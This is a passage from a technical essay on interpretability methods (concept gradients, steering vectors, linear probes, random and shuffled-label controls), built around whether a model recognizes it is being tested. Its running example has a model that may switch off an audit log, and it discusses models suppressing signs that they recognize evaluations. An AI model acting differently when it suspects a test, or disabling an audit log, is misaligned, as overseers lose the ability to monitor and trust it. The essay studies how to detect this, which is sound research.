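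The directions showed the same pattern. Two directions from the same framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different framings had a cosine of 0.37. That is still well above zero, which suggests that the framings have something in common. But near-perfect agreement between two halves of a dataset is not evidence that the direction would stay the same if the wording changed.

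Noël also estimated how reliably a study could rank models by their scores, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The estimate was 0.018 for a single pair of framings. It would rise to only 0.021 with unlimited test items, but to 0.54 with unlimited framings. Collecting more conversations therefore hardly helps if they all use the same prompt.

Implementation choices that papers often leave out also had a large effect. Noël compared 12 versions of the code that all fitted a published description but differed in details such as which layers they included, whether they shortened long prompts and how they encoded line breaks. These differences accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the score, more than any other single source.

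### A crossed design

The practical remedy is to test every combination of template, label pair and question polarity. For the accounting case, a researcher could write six templates, use three label pairs ("Yes" and "No", "True" and "False", "A" and "B"), and ask each question in both polarities. That makes 36 measurements per conversation, each requiring one forward and one backward pass. The templates should differ in wording, format and placement, and some should avoid naming the concept.

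Before looking at any results, the researcher should fix the templates, the label tokens and their variants, the layer and position, the treatment of line breaks and long prompts, and the rule for combining the measurements. Otherwise it is too easy to justify dropping a template whose results differ from the rest. The researcher can exclude prompts that fail for a technical reason, such as a very low total probability on the label tokens, but only by a threshold chosen in advance.

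The researcher first corrects for polarity within each combination of template and label pair, then averages over label pairs to get one value per template. Suppose that the effect of including the audit log passage on the concept term is 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 for the six templates (invented numbers). The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.26. If we treat the templates as a sample of those that someone might reasonably have written, the 95% interval for the mean is about 0.03 to 0.57. A fair report would give the mean and the standard deviation, and would say that the effect was negative for one of the six templates.

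The 36 measurements are not independent, since those that share a template tend to be wrong in the same way. Noël found that ignoring this structure in his own data raised the apparent reliability of the full design from 0.26 to 0.63. Similarly, running 200 conversations through one template can produce a very narrow interval, but the interval applies only to that template.

For directions, the corresponding figure is the average cosine between polarity-corrected gradients from different templates, all taken at the same activation. If these gradients disagreed as much as Noël's directions did, with a typical cosine of 0.37, one template's gradient would have a cosine of about 0.61 with the average over very many templates. Averaging six gradients, each first scaled to length 1, would raise that cosine to about 0.88.

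## Comparing the gradient with steering vectors and trained probes

A concept gradient that is consistent across templates can still be compared with directions found by other methods. In the accounting case, a researcher could collect test and non-test conversations, then use their activations at the same layer and position to compute a difference of means and train a linear probe. The resulting directions often differ considerably from the gradient of the log-odds of "Yes" against "No".

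The gradient, the steering vector and the trained probe can give different results even when each is computed correctly. The steering vector, a difference of means, shows where the tests lie relative to the other conversations. A linear probe finds the score that best separates the two groups, and a gradient measures what the later layers respond to.

### A two-dimensional example

In this invented example, each activation $h$ has two numbers, which depend on how test-like the conversation is ($c$) and how formally the user writes ($n$). The model represents the first property along $a = (1, 0)$ and the second along $b = (0.8, 0.6)$, so $h = ca + nb$. The later layers' log-odds for "Is this a test?" are $w \cdot h$, and they depend on $c$ but not on $n$. The vector $w$ must therefore satisfy $w \cdot a = 1$ and $w \cdot b = 0$, which gives $w = (1, -1.33)$.

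If tests are no more formal than other conversations, the difference of means points along $a$. The gradient is $w$, and its cosine with $a$ is only 0.6, because formality also raises the first number and the later layers have to use the second number to estimate how much to subtract.

A unit step along $a$ raises the log-odds by 1, while a unit step along the gradient $w$ raises them by 1.67. For small steps of equal length, the gradient always gives the largest increase. The step along $w$ also shifts the formality by −1.33. This doesn't harm the answer here, but other parts of a real model would also use the formality, and perhaps no real conversation has this combination of values. This is one way that following a gradient can produce the unrealistic text that Dathathri and colleagues had to guard against.

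The linear probe also depends on how much the activations vary within each group. Suppose random noise has a variance of 1 in every direction and formality adds variance along $b$. The best linear probe is then the difference of means multiplied by the inverse of the within-group covariance.

| Variance from formality (invented) | Probe direction | Cosine with the difference of means | Cosine with the gradient |
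|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1 | (0.68, −0.24) | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 9 | (0.42, −0.43) | 0.70 | 0.99 |

Every row uses the same model and the same gradient, and only the probe's training conversations differ. When formality varies a lot in those conversations, the probe has to learn to ignore it, as the later layers do, and ends up close to the gradient. Uniformly formal conversations don't train the probe to ignore formality. A high cosine between a probe and a gradient can therefore depend as much on the dataset as on the model.

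The difference of means depends on the dataset too. If the tests were also more formal by 0.5, the difference of means would become $a + 0.5b = (1.4, 0.3)$, and its cosine with the gradient would fall from 0.60 to 0.42. Adding this vector to an activation would still raise the log-odds by exactly 1, because the later layers do not use the extra formality.

### Why the product is safer than the cosine

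The product $g \cdot v$ of a gradient $g$ and a steering vector $v$ predicts the effect of adding $v$ to the activations. This product doesn't depend on which coordinates we use to describe the activations, but the cosine between $g$ and $v$ does.

To see this, suppose that we switch to new coordinates, $h' = Ah$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix. The steering vector becomes $Av$. The gradient becomes $A^{-\top}g$ (the inverse of $A$, transposed, times $g$), since it has to give the same log-odds for the same activation. Their product is

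$$(A^{-\top}g)^\top (Av) = g^\top A^{-1}A\,v = g \cdot v.$$

In the example, we could describe each activation by its test-likeness and formality, $(c, n)$, instead of its two raw numbers. The direction $a$ would be (1, 0) in these coordinates, and so would the gradient, because the log-odds equal $c$. Their cosine would rise from 0.6 to 1, but their dot product would still be 1.

It is less clear how much this matters for a real transformer. Rotating the coordinates preserves cosines, but stretching some directions more than others changes them. In a network without normalization, one could stretch what every layer writes and undo the stretch in what every layer reads, which would change the cosines a lot without changing the network's outputs. Transformers normalize activations using their ordinary length, so the same change would preserve their outputs only approximately, and the ordinary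 cosine isn't completely arbitrary. Still, training doesn't directly reward the model for placing a concept at a small angle to the direction that later layers use to read it.

A linear probe is the same kind of object as the gradient, because both turn an activation into a score, and a probe's weight vector is the gradient of its own score. A steering vector or a difference of means is a displacement from one activation to another. This distinction affected how Sadeghi and Becker moved directions between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using linear maps fitted between the models' activations on neutral text. A steering vector is multiplied by the map from the old model to the new one, but a probe has to be multiplied by the transpose of the map from the new model to the old one, as would a concept gradient. After the move, probes kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance performance,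 and differences of means kept 44 to 93% of their steering effect.

The causal inner product, which Sadeghi and Becker credit to a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues, is a proposal for choosing the geometry in a principled way. It replaces the ordinary product $u \cdot v$ with $u^\top M v$, and chooses $M$ so that concepts which can vary independently count as perpendicular. If test-likeness and formality are independent in this sense, the example needs

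$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1.33 \\ -1.33 & 4.56 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With this choice, $a^\top M b = 0$ and $Ma = w$. Multiplying by $M$ converts the direction for adding the concept into the direction for reading it, so the two directions are different forms of one representation of the concept.

The proposal requires someone to decide which concepts are independent, and the conversion only works if they are also independent in the model's computation. If the later layers used formality as evidence of a test, the gradient would still have a formality component in the new coordinates. That component would reflect how the model actually answers the question, and no choice of $M$ that keeps the two concepts perpendicular would remove it.

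Evidence also suggests that cosines are a poor guide in practice. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studied two behaviors of Gemma-2-2B-it, one of which was wrapping JSON (a data format) in unwanted code-fence marks. The researchers stopped this completely by adding the unembedding vector for an opening brace minus the one for a code fence. The resulting vector is the log-odds gradient at the very end of the network, although they added it in the last six layers. A difference of means for the same behavior was nearly perpendicular to this vector, so a low cosine did not mean that the behavior was hard to steer.

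The other behavior was making up answers about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A difference-of-means vector separated invented names from real ones perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often. The vector had a cosine of −0.06 with a refusal direction built from unembedding vectors.

Galeone and colleagues put more weight on a second comparison, between that refusal direction and a detection direction also built from unembedding vectors. The cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, and they interpret this consistency as a lasting feature of how language models work. But it may instead be due to overlap between the word lists behind the two directions. "I" counts positively in both, "The" counts negatively in both, and "It" has opposite signs. If all the unembedding vectors were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give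 a cosine of 0.11. The steering results are better evidence of a gap between detection and control, though most come from a few dozen questions per condition.

### Detection against steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of how well the same vectors detect concepts and steer towards them. It tested 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, a language model wrote responses that included it as positive examples, and ordinary responses served as negative examples. Each method had 144 training examples per concept.

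The detection score is the AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the researchers added the vector while the model answered ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is close to zero if any rating is.

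| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference of means and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. Choosing sparse autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but slightly hurt steering. A good detection score is therefore almost no evidence that a vector will steer. A single vector did reasonably well at both tasks when it was trained for both.

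The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted the words in the text, without access to the model's activations, reached 0.914. Many of the concepts evidently change a response's vocabulary so much that almost any supervised method can detect them. It should be harder to detect whether a conversation is secretly a test, and the difference of means may do worse than the probe on that task.

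Sadeghi and Becker found exactly this for truthfulness and sentiment. Their directions come from the formula

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the groups, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the formula corrects for it. (The template lens uses almost the same formula.) Small values of $\lambda$ give a probe, and very large ones give back $\Delta\mu$. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means.

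To compare steering fairly, the researchers adjusted the strength of each direction until it disturbed the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same amount. The best probe then moved the model towards true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference of means did, but it steered sentiment about as well. Some directions between these two appeared to steer sentiment 27 to 56% better than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text to build the directions and to steer.

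AxBench also includes two gradient methods, which did worse than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.246 and 0.426. These scores aren't direct evidence against concept gradients, because the methods score individual tokens by differentiating the output of a separate classifier trained on the activations, not the model's own probability for the concept's name. An AUROC of 0.246 also means that examples with the concept usually scored lower than examples without it, so reversing the sign would give 0.754. A mismatch between the sign convention and the task seems likelier than a total lack of information.

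The supervised steering vector is closer to a concept gradient, because it uses gradients to find a vector that makes the model more likely to write the positive examples. It scored 0.912 on detection but had the lowest steering score of all, 0.026. I would not infer much about concept gradients from these scores, because the supervised vector comes from a whole training run rather than a single derivative, and its length followed a different rule from the other vectors.

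### What makes a direction effective

The three factors that Shafran and Geva identified explain much of this pattern. The effect of a steering vector depends on how much room the total probability $P$ of the concept's words has to change, how much the vector can change the output, and how well the vector aligns with those words.

The researchers tested the capacity and alignment factors on 16,000 web texts of 256 tokens. They added difference-of-means vectors for 50 concepts at one of the last eight positions, then compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity reduced the steering effect by 84%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, making a concept's words less likely when its vector was added.

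Capacity and alignment both depend on where the vector is added. Using the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the researchers measured how adding a vector for "green" at different words would affect the model's answer. The last position had the highest capacity, but the vector's alignment was only 0.14 there and 0.88 at the earlier word "green". The first-order effect of adding it at "green" was 3.2 times as large as at the last position. A researcher who compared the gradient with the steering vector only at the end of the prompt would have greatly underestimated the effect the vector could have.

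Capacity also helps explain the AxBench results. Across the four models, differences of means had 26.4% more capacity than linear probes of the same length. A probe gains accuracy from any direction that helps separate the examples, including directions that the later layers barely respond to. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to 128 high-capacity directions, median steering performance improved by 17% (Llama) to 118% (Gemma), while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The restricted probes often did about as well as a plain difference of means, so the restriction is more useful for explaining the results than as a new way to steer.

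Their results are less encouraging for anyone who wants one gradient to stand for a concept. In each context, they computed the direction that would best promote the concept,

$$v^* \propto (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla P,$$

where $G$ measures how strongly the whole output responds to each direction. This has the same form as Sadeghi and Becker's formula, but it corrects the gradient for its side effects on the output instead of correcting the difference of means for the spread of the examples. In early layers, the best directions for one concept in two different contexts were nearly perpendicular. In later layers their cosine was still below 0.2 in most of the models. A direction borrowed from another context kept at most 40% of the alignment of the local one.

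These corrected directions may vary more than plain gradients do, and the concept was absent from the contexts. Still, we should expect a low cosine between one conversation's gradient and a difference of means, even for a concept the model uses all the time. Averaging the gradients first, as the Jacobian lens does, makes the comparison fairer.

### Why steering vectors are unreliable

A steering vector that works on average can fail or have the opposite effect on individual prompts. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for properties of the training data that predict these failures. He steered Llama-2-7B-Chat with difference-of-means vectors, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality.

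Each pair of training examples gives one activation difference $d_j$, and the steering vector $v$ is the average of these differences. Braun found that steering was more reliable for behaviors whose individual differences pointed in similar directions to $v$, and for those whose positive and negative activations were well separated along $v$. Researchers can check both properties before steering the model.

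Gradients suggest why agreement among the differences should matter. In conversation $i$, the first-order effect of the steering vector is

$$g_i \cdot v = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g_i \cdot d_j,$$

where $m$ is the number of training pairs. If the differences point in many directions, terms with opposite signs cancel and little is left. But the effect can also vary because the gradient $g_i$ changes from one conversation to the next, which Braun's measures don't capture and Shafran and Geva's results suggest is common. A researcher can tell these two problems apart by computing $g_i \cdot v$ for a set of held-out conversations. If the training differences agree but the products change sign, the later layers are responding differently in different contexts.

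Braun also trained steering vectors with seven types of prompt, and vectors for the same behavior pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well. Similarly, in the two-dimensional example, $(1, 0)$ and $(1.4, 0.3)$ both raise the log-odds by 1. Two steering vectors can have the same effect while differing in components that the later layers don't use, so a low cosine between them is not evidence that they represent different concepts.

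His results come from one model, and steering results often don't carry over to others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models showed no improvement and some got worse, even after a search for good settings. So failing to steer one model towards "test" is weak evidence about another.

### When probes and outputs come apart

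A model can represent a concept that its next-word prediction doesn't depend on. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harassment report that quotes an abusive message and continues with "The platform". The model may predict the harmless word "removed" even though it represents the message as toxic.

The researchers replaced the MLP blocks of Gemma-2-2B (the parts of each layer that process one position at a time) with sparse features so they could trace which features contributed to the score of a linear probe for toxicity and which contributed to the logit of the next word. Then they removed the features that appeared in only one of the two sets.

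| What the researchers removed | Toxicity probe score | Next words changed | Truthfulness probe score | Next words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Features behind the probe only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Features behind the output only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |

Across all four concepts, removing the output-only features changed the next word in 92 to 100% of cases and hardly affected the probe scores. The separation between output-only and probe-only features is very clear for toxicity but weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features lowered the score less and changed the next word in a quarter of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing those features didn't lower the truthfulness score at all.

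Part of the separation comes from how the researchers chose the features. If a feature contributes to the probe but is missing from the output set, the tracing had already found that it matters little for the next word. The researchers could not have known in advance how much of the probe score such features account for, which was about 60% for toxicity.

The study also used the gradient of whatever word the model was about to write, rather than the gradient of its answer to "Is this message toxic?", which might well involve the same features as the probe. For the accounting case, the study is a good reason not to treat the gradient of an ordinary next word as a measure of what the model has recognized, but it doesn't show how far to trust the gradient of a direct question.

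*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) comes closer to that question. For each pair of events, it asks a model whether the first causes the second and whether the second causes the first, then compares each yes-or-no answer with a linear probe on the activations from the same forward pass. It concludes that models can encode the direction of causation even when their answers don't express it. If answers to "Is this a test?" have the same problem, a log-odds gradient would describe what influences a poor answer, and a probe could find information that the answer leaves out.

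Grammar is a milder case, in which the model's output and the probe's scores are correlated but measure different things. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained linear probes to tell 50,000 ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. In six models, they compared the probe's scores with the log-probability the model gave each sentence, divided by the sentence's length. The rank correlation was 0.23 to 0.31 on one benchmark, 0.34 to 0.47 on another and 0.09 to 0.30 on a third.

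The probes were better at recognizing grammatical sentences, and the log-probabilities were better at recognizing plausible ones. This makes sense because a sentence can be unlikely for many reasons besides bad grammar. The same activations contained both kinds of information, since a linear model could also predict log-probability from them with an $R^2$ between 0.51 and 0.73.

The study compared scores rather than gradients, and the probability of a whole sentence isn't the probability of a label word such as "grammatical", but its results on a Dutch benchmark are still useful for concept probes. The log-probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B picked the grammatical sentence from two nearly identical ones 84% of the time, compared with 77% for the probe. When the task was to rank all the sentences together, the probe did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.65 against 0.62. Pairing cancels the other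 factors that affect a sentence's probability, and comparing the accounting conversation with and without the audit log passage does the same.

### What agreement and disagreement justify

The most useful comparison is between the gradient $g$ in a held-out conversation and the difference of means $\Delta\mu$ from other conversations. If $g \cdot \Delta\mu$ is clearly positive, and adding $\Delta\mu$ raises the log-odds by about that much, then something that differs between tests and ordinary use affects the model's answer, which we couldn't establish from either vector alone. How large the effect should be depends on how much random vectors of the same length change the log-odds.

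Both vectors may reflect something other than the concept of a test, such as tidiness if the tests are also tidier. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) rightly draws a limited conclusion from a similar result. Steering along the direction of a probe for correct answers changed a model's error rate, while random directions changed it by only 0.8 percentage points. The paper concludes that the probe's direction helps produce the output, but that the result doesn't show how many dimensions the mechanism occupies.

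A linear probe can also agree with the gradient because of how its training data was labeled. If the labels come from the model's own answers, the probe learns to predict the log-odds, so its weights will tend to resemble the gradient of the log-odds, especially near the last layer. The comparison is a stronger test if the labels are based on the facts.

When a probe separates the groups well but $g \cdot \Delta\mu$ is close to zero, the information is present at that position but has little first-order effect on this answer. Before concluding that the model does not use the information, a researcher should take a finite step along $\Delta\mu$, try earlier positions, and compute the gradient of the action as well as the answer.

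A consistently negative product is more worth investigating than one near zero. It means that making the activation more like those of real tests makes the model less likely to output "Yes". The cause could be a yes-bias that differs between the groups or a badly chosen label token, but the model could also be recognizing tests and suppressing "Yes", much as the "France" direction helped keep "France" out of an answer.

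The remaining pattern is a long gradient that is nearly perpendicular to $\Delta\mu$ and to the other differences between real conversations. Such a gradient may be useful for steering, but it isn't evidence that real conversations move the model's activations in that direction.

Comparing the product $g \cdot \Delta\mu$ with the actual gap in the answers also helps. Suppose the log-odds of "Yes" average 2.0 higher for tests than for ordinary use, and $g \cdot \Delta\mu$ averages 0.3 (invented numbers). To first order, the difference at this layer and position then accounts for about 15% of the gap. The rest must come through other positions or from curvature, and patching the activations at several positions together would show how much each contributes.

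## Controls and baselines for the size of an intervention's effect

Suppose a researcher adds a vector along the concept gradient to the model's activations in the accounting case, and the log-odds of "Yes" to "Is this a test?" rise by 3.2. Random vectors of the same length typically shift them by 0.05 (both numbers are invented). A gradient for almost any word would also have a much larger effect than random vectors, so the 64-fold difference is not strong evidence that the researcher has found how the model represents a test.

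### Why beating a random vector proves little

To first order, adding a vector $v$ of length 1 changes the log-odds by

$$g \cdot v = \|g\| \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and the gradient $g$. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $v$ points along $g$.

A random vector usually has a tiny cosine with the gradient $g$. The squared cosines between $g$ and any full set of $d$ perpendicular directions add up to 1, and a random vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so its squared cosine with $g$ averages $1/d$. Its typical cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 1/64 for an activation with 4,096 numbers. Fewer than one random vector in ten billion would have even a tenth of the gradient's effect, so a significance test against random vectors will give a tiny p-value even for a gradient that has nothing to do with the concept being probed.

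The gradient for "Is this a wedding?" also raises the log-odds of its own "Yes" about 64 times as much as a random vector does, even though the accounting conversation does not involve a wedding. This ratio depends only on the number of dimensions.

Random vectors are still useful for checking whether any vector of this length would disturb the answer. Damage to the model can look like a move towards "test" because it pulls negative log-odds up towards zero. If random vectors of equal length barely change the answer, general damage is a less likely explanation for the effect.

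Random directions are also a common control for detection. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* drew random directions at every layer of six models and used them to separate 100 prompts from a benchmark from 100 real chats. Over 10 repetitions, the random directions' AUROC stayed close to 0.5, while the directions built from contrasting prompts reached 0.7 or more. The random average had to be close to 0.5, because a random vector is as likely to point one way as the other, and reversing it turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2. The narrow spread around 0.5 is more informative, because it shows that an arbitrary direction wasn't enough to separate the two sets. But a direction that tracked only the format of benchmark questions would also have scored higher than the random ones.

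### Vectors that resemble real changes

Activations from real text vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in most others. A random vector spreads its length evenly over all directions, so most of it lies in directions where real activations hardly vary and may have no effect on later layers.

For example, suppose that 40 of the 4,096 directions carry half of the variance, shared equally, and that the gradient lies entirely within those 40. A random vector with the same spread as real activations then has a typical squared cosine with the gradient of 0.5/40, or a cosine of 0.11. The gradient's advantage over this vector is 9 times, down from 64 times.

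Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested several such baselines by adding vectors to the activations for about 2 million tokens and measuring how much the next-token probabilities changed. Vectors matched to the spread of real activations had clearly larger effects than random vectors drawn equally from all directions. The choice of baseline also changed a conclusion about sparse autoencoders. Their features always had more effect than the random vectors, but had more or less effect than the matched vectors depending on the type of autoencoder.

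In the same experiments, vectors that moved the current activation towards an activation from another text changed the output more than the differences between two other activations did. Vectors of the first kind contain the negative of the current activation, so they also remove what was there. A steering vector only adds something, so the difference between two other activations is a fairer control. Researchers can easily produce one by taking activations from two randomly chosen conversations at the same layer and position, subtracting one from the other and rescaling the result. Lee and Heimersheim found almost no difference between these vectors and artificial ones with the right covariance, so estimating a covariance matrix isn't necessary.

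This control tests whether any realistic change in the conversation would have moved the answer as much. Accounting for the gradient's built-in advantage still requires a comparison with other gradients.

### Gradients for control labels

A control label is an unrelated word similar in frequency and form to the real label. The researcher puts both through the same procedure, including the templates, polarity correction and averaging. For "test", suitable controls might be "wedding", "harvest" and "sonnet". The control and real labels should also start from similar log-odds, because otherwise saturation in the model can make one gradient look weaker than another.

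It's tempting to check that each gradient has its greatest effect on its own label. At a given activation this is guaranteed. If $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the gradients for two labels, a unit step along $g_b$ changes the score of label $a$ by

$$\frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\|g_b\|} \leq \|g_a\|,$$

and a unit step along $g_a$ changes it by exactly $\|g_a\|$. A table in which every gradient wins on its own label would look like evidence of specificity, but any set of labels would produce one.

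The comparison becomes informative when the researcher measures an outcome that was not used to compute the gradients, such as whether the model switches off the audit log. If the "wedding" gradient makes the model less likely to switch off the log by as much as the "test" gradient does, the effect is not specific to tests. If the "test" gradient has a much larger effect than 39 control gradients, the difference is hard to explain by geometry alone.

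The number of controls limits how small a p-value can be. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the formula

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1},$$

where $B$ is the number of controls and $k$ is how many of them had an effect at least as large as the real one. Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the rate of false positives at or below the chosen level even when $B$ is small. With 19 controls the smallest possible value is 0.05, and with 39 it is 0.025. The formula treats the real label as one more draw from the same pool, so it works only if the control labels are comparable to it.

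### Shuffled class labels and untrained models

The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Interpretability methods can fail in similar ways, and two controls catch different versions of the problem.

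Shuffling the "test" and "ordinary use" labels among the example conversations and repeating the whole procedure shows how much apparent structure comes from noise. With 4,096 dimensions and 200 examples, a linear probe can usually separate any labeling of its training data perfectly, so only its accuracy on new conversations is meaningful. Noise can also separate the means of two groups. If activations typically lie 40 units from their average, the means of two random groups of 16 will be about 14 units apart.

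For a fixed direction that wasn't fitted to the labels, such as a gradient, the range of shuffled results can be calculated from the sample size. With 100 conversations in each class, the AUROC will fall between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95% of the time if the direction is unrelated to the classes.

If several conversations share a template, the researcher should shuffle whole templates instead of single conversations. Shuffling breaks every association with the class, including those of format and length, so a probe for format will easily pass this control.

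Running the procedure on an untrained model tests another explanation, that the signal was already in the text and would survive almost any computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained linear probes on BERT, an early language model, to recognize positive and negative film reviews. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 copies of the network with random weights. A random network still mixes the words of a review in a consistent way, and words like "awful" are enough to classify many reviews.

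Some findings hold up under this control. For Pythia-160m, a small model, the paper predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names. The input embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through layers with random weights reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's last layers exceeded the random ones by about 25 standard deviations. So the trained layers do add some information about geography, but comparing them only with guessing would have overstated how much, because a lot of it was already in the embeddings.

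A layer can fail to beat the control even when its activations contain the information. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, because much of the information is available from each word alone. This control is therefore essential for the claim that the model *computes* something, and less important for the claim that its activations contain it.

A variant for gradient readouts takes less compute. The researcher applies a random rotation to the activations but not to the gradient, which preserves all distances between activations but makes the gradient's direction arbitrary relative to them. The variant isn't useful for a linear probe retrained after the rotation, because the probe would find the rotated direction.

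### What the text alone gives away

A classifier that uses only the words in a dataset measures how well the answer can be predicted without access to the model. In *AxBench*, counting words detected concepts almost as well as the best vectors did. Probes did better in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). A standard text classifier trained on word frequencies, with more weight given to rare words, did significantly worse than an activation probe on the evaluation datasets, so the probe must have used something beyond vocabulary.

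For evaluation awareness, format is an even greater concern than vocabulary. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* trained ordinary probes to separate evaluation from deployment, then tested them on real requests written like benchmark questions. At every layer, the probes classified more than 94% of these requests as evaluations. They also classified every prompt from two safety benchmarks as deployment. A second probe, which classified the other prompts by purpose rather than format, made the same error. Using either kind of probe to find out whether a model recognizes safety tests would give a misleading answer.

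*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found similar signs in Gemma-3-1B-Instruct. Of the sparse autoencoder features that differed most between evaluation and deployment prompts, most corresponded to formatting. The features closest to the evaluation direction responded to digits and capital letters. No feature had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with that direction.

A text-only baseline can use a single feature of the prompt. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with classifiers that used only prompt length or the presence of special tokens. Another option is to remove such cues from the data. For some probes in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the positive examples are sentences in which a model first remarks that it may be in an evaluation, and the negatives are sentences of matching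 length and format from reasoning without any such remark. No prompt contributes to both the training and test data, so a probe can't score well by memorizing prompts.

When a text-only classifier matches the probe, the model may still have the concept, but the dataset can't distinguish a model that recognizes tests from one that only detects surface features of the text. Comparing the accounting conversation with and without its audit log passage has the same weakness, because the passage also adds new words. A better comparison replaces the passage with one of equal length that mentions an audit log but offers no way to switch it off.

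### Equal strength, fluency and unrelated questions

Two steering methods can differ in effect because one changes the activations more. The multiplier has a different meaning for each method, so it is not a fair measure of strength. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) instead plotted each method's success against the distance between the original and the altered activation, adjusted for scale. They tested the logit lens, the tuned lens, sparse autoencoders, linear probes and steering vectors on four models, with ten simple topics such as chess and coffee. They used open-ended prompts because a question with one right answer leaves little room for a change of topic. The logit lens generally did best at a given distance.

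The simplest way to match vectors is to give them equal length, but a vector that lies in directions the model is sensitive to disturbs it more than another of the same length. Sadeghi and Becker remove this difference by adjusting each vector until it disturbs predictions on neutral text by the same amount. This can also remove part of the effect of interest, so both comparisons are worth reporting.

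Fluency checks guard against counting an intervention as successful steering when it has only made the model incoherent. Bhalla and colleagues used another language model to rate the text's coherence and calculate its perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is. Interventions often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. For a probe that reads only one token, researchers can first check the total probability of the label tokens, then generate a short continuation to see whether the model still makes sense.

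Researchers can use unrelated questions to test whether the vector has a broader effect than they think. If adding the "test" vector also raises the log-odds of "Yes" to "Is Paris in Germany?", at least part of its effect is a general push towards "Yes". When the outcome is an action, the equivalent control is an unrelated choice between a cautious and a careless option, because the vector may make the model more careful about everything without making it suspect a test.

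### Choosing layers and strengths on separate data

Reporting only the best of many settings can inflate a result. If 80 settings work equally well and their measurements are independent, the best measurement is on average about 2.4 standard errors above the true value. In a real sweep, the inflation is usually smaller but still present, because neighboring layers give similar results.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* built a probe from each of six datasets at each of 80 layers, 480 in all. It used one dataset to choose the best layer for each group of probes and then validated the six chosen probes on other datasets. Strength, template and label pair should also be chosen on one dataset and validated on others. These settings and the layer should be tuned separately for each control vector, because running the control gradients at a layer tuned for the "test"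 gradient puts them at a disadvantage.

### Dose-response curves

Measuring the effect at only one strength can't distinguish a steady influence from a sudden breakdown. A dose-response curve plots the effect against the length of the vector, both added and subtracted. Its slope near zero should match the gradient's prediction. The useful range lies between there and the large strengths at which the model breaks down.

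The shape of the curve relating an intervention's size to its effect depends on how the effect is measured. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved 1,000 activations in small steps towards other real activations or towards random ones with the same mean and covariance. The output hardly changed at first and then changed sharply. Lee and Heimersheim found a similar plateau. Both measured the change in output with the KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. For small steps, the KL divergence grows with the square of the step, so its curve starts flat even if every logit changes at a constant rate. A plateau in the KL divergence is therefore not enough to show that the model is insensitive to small changes. Log-odds curves don't start flat for this reason.

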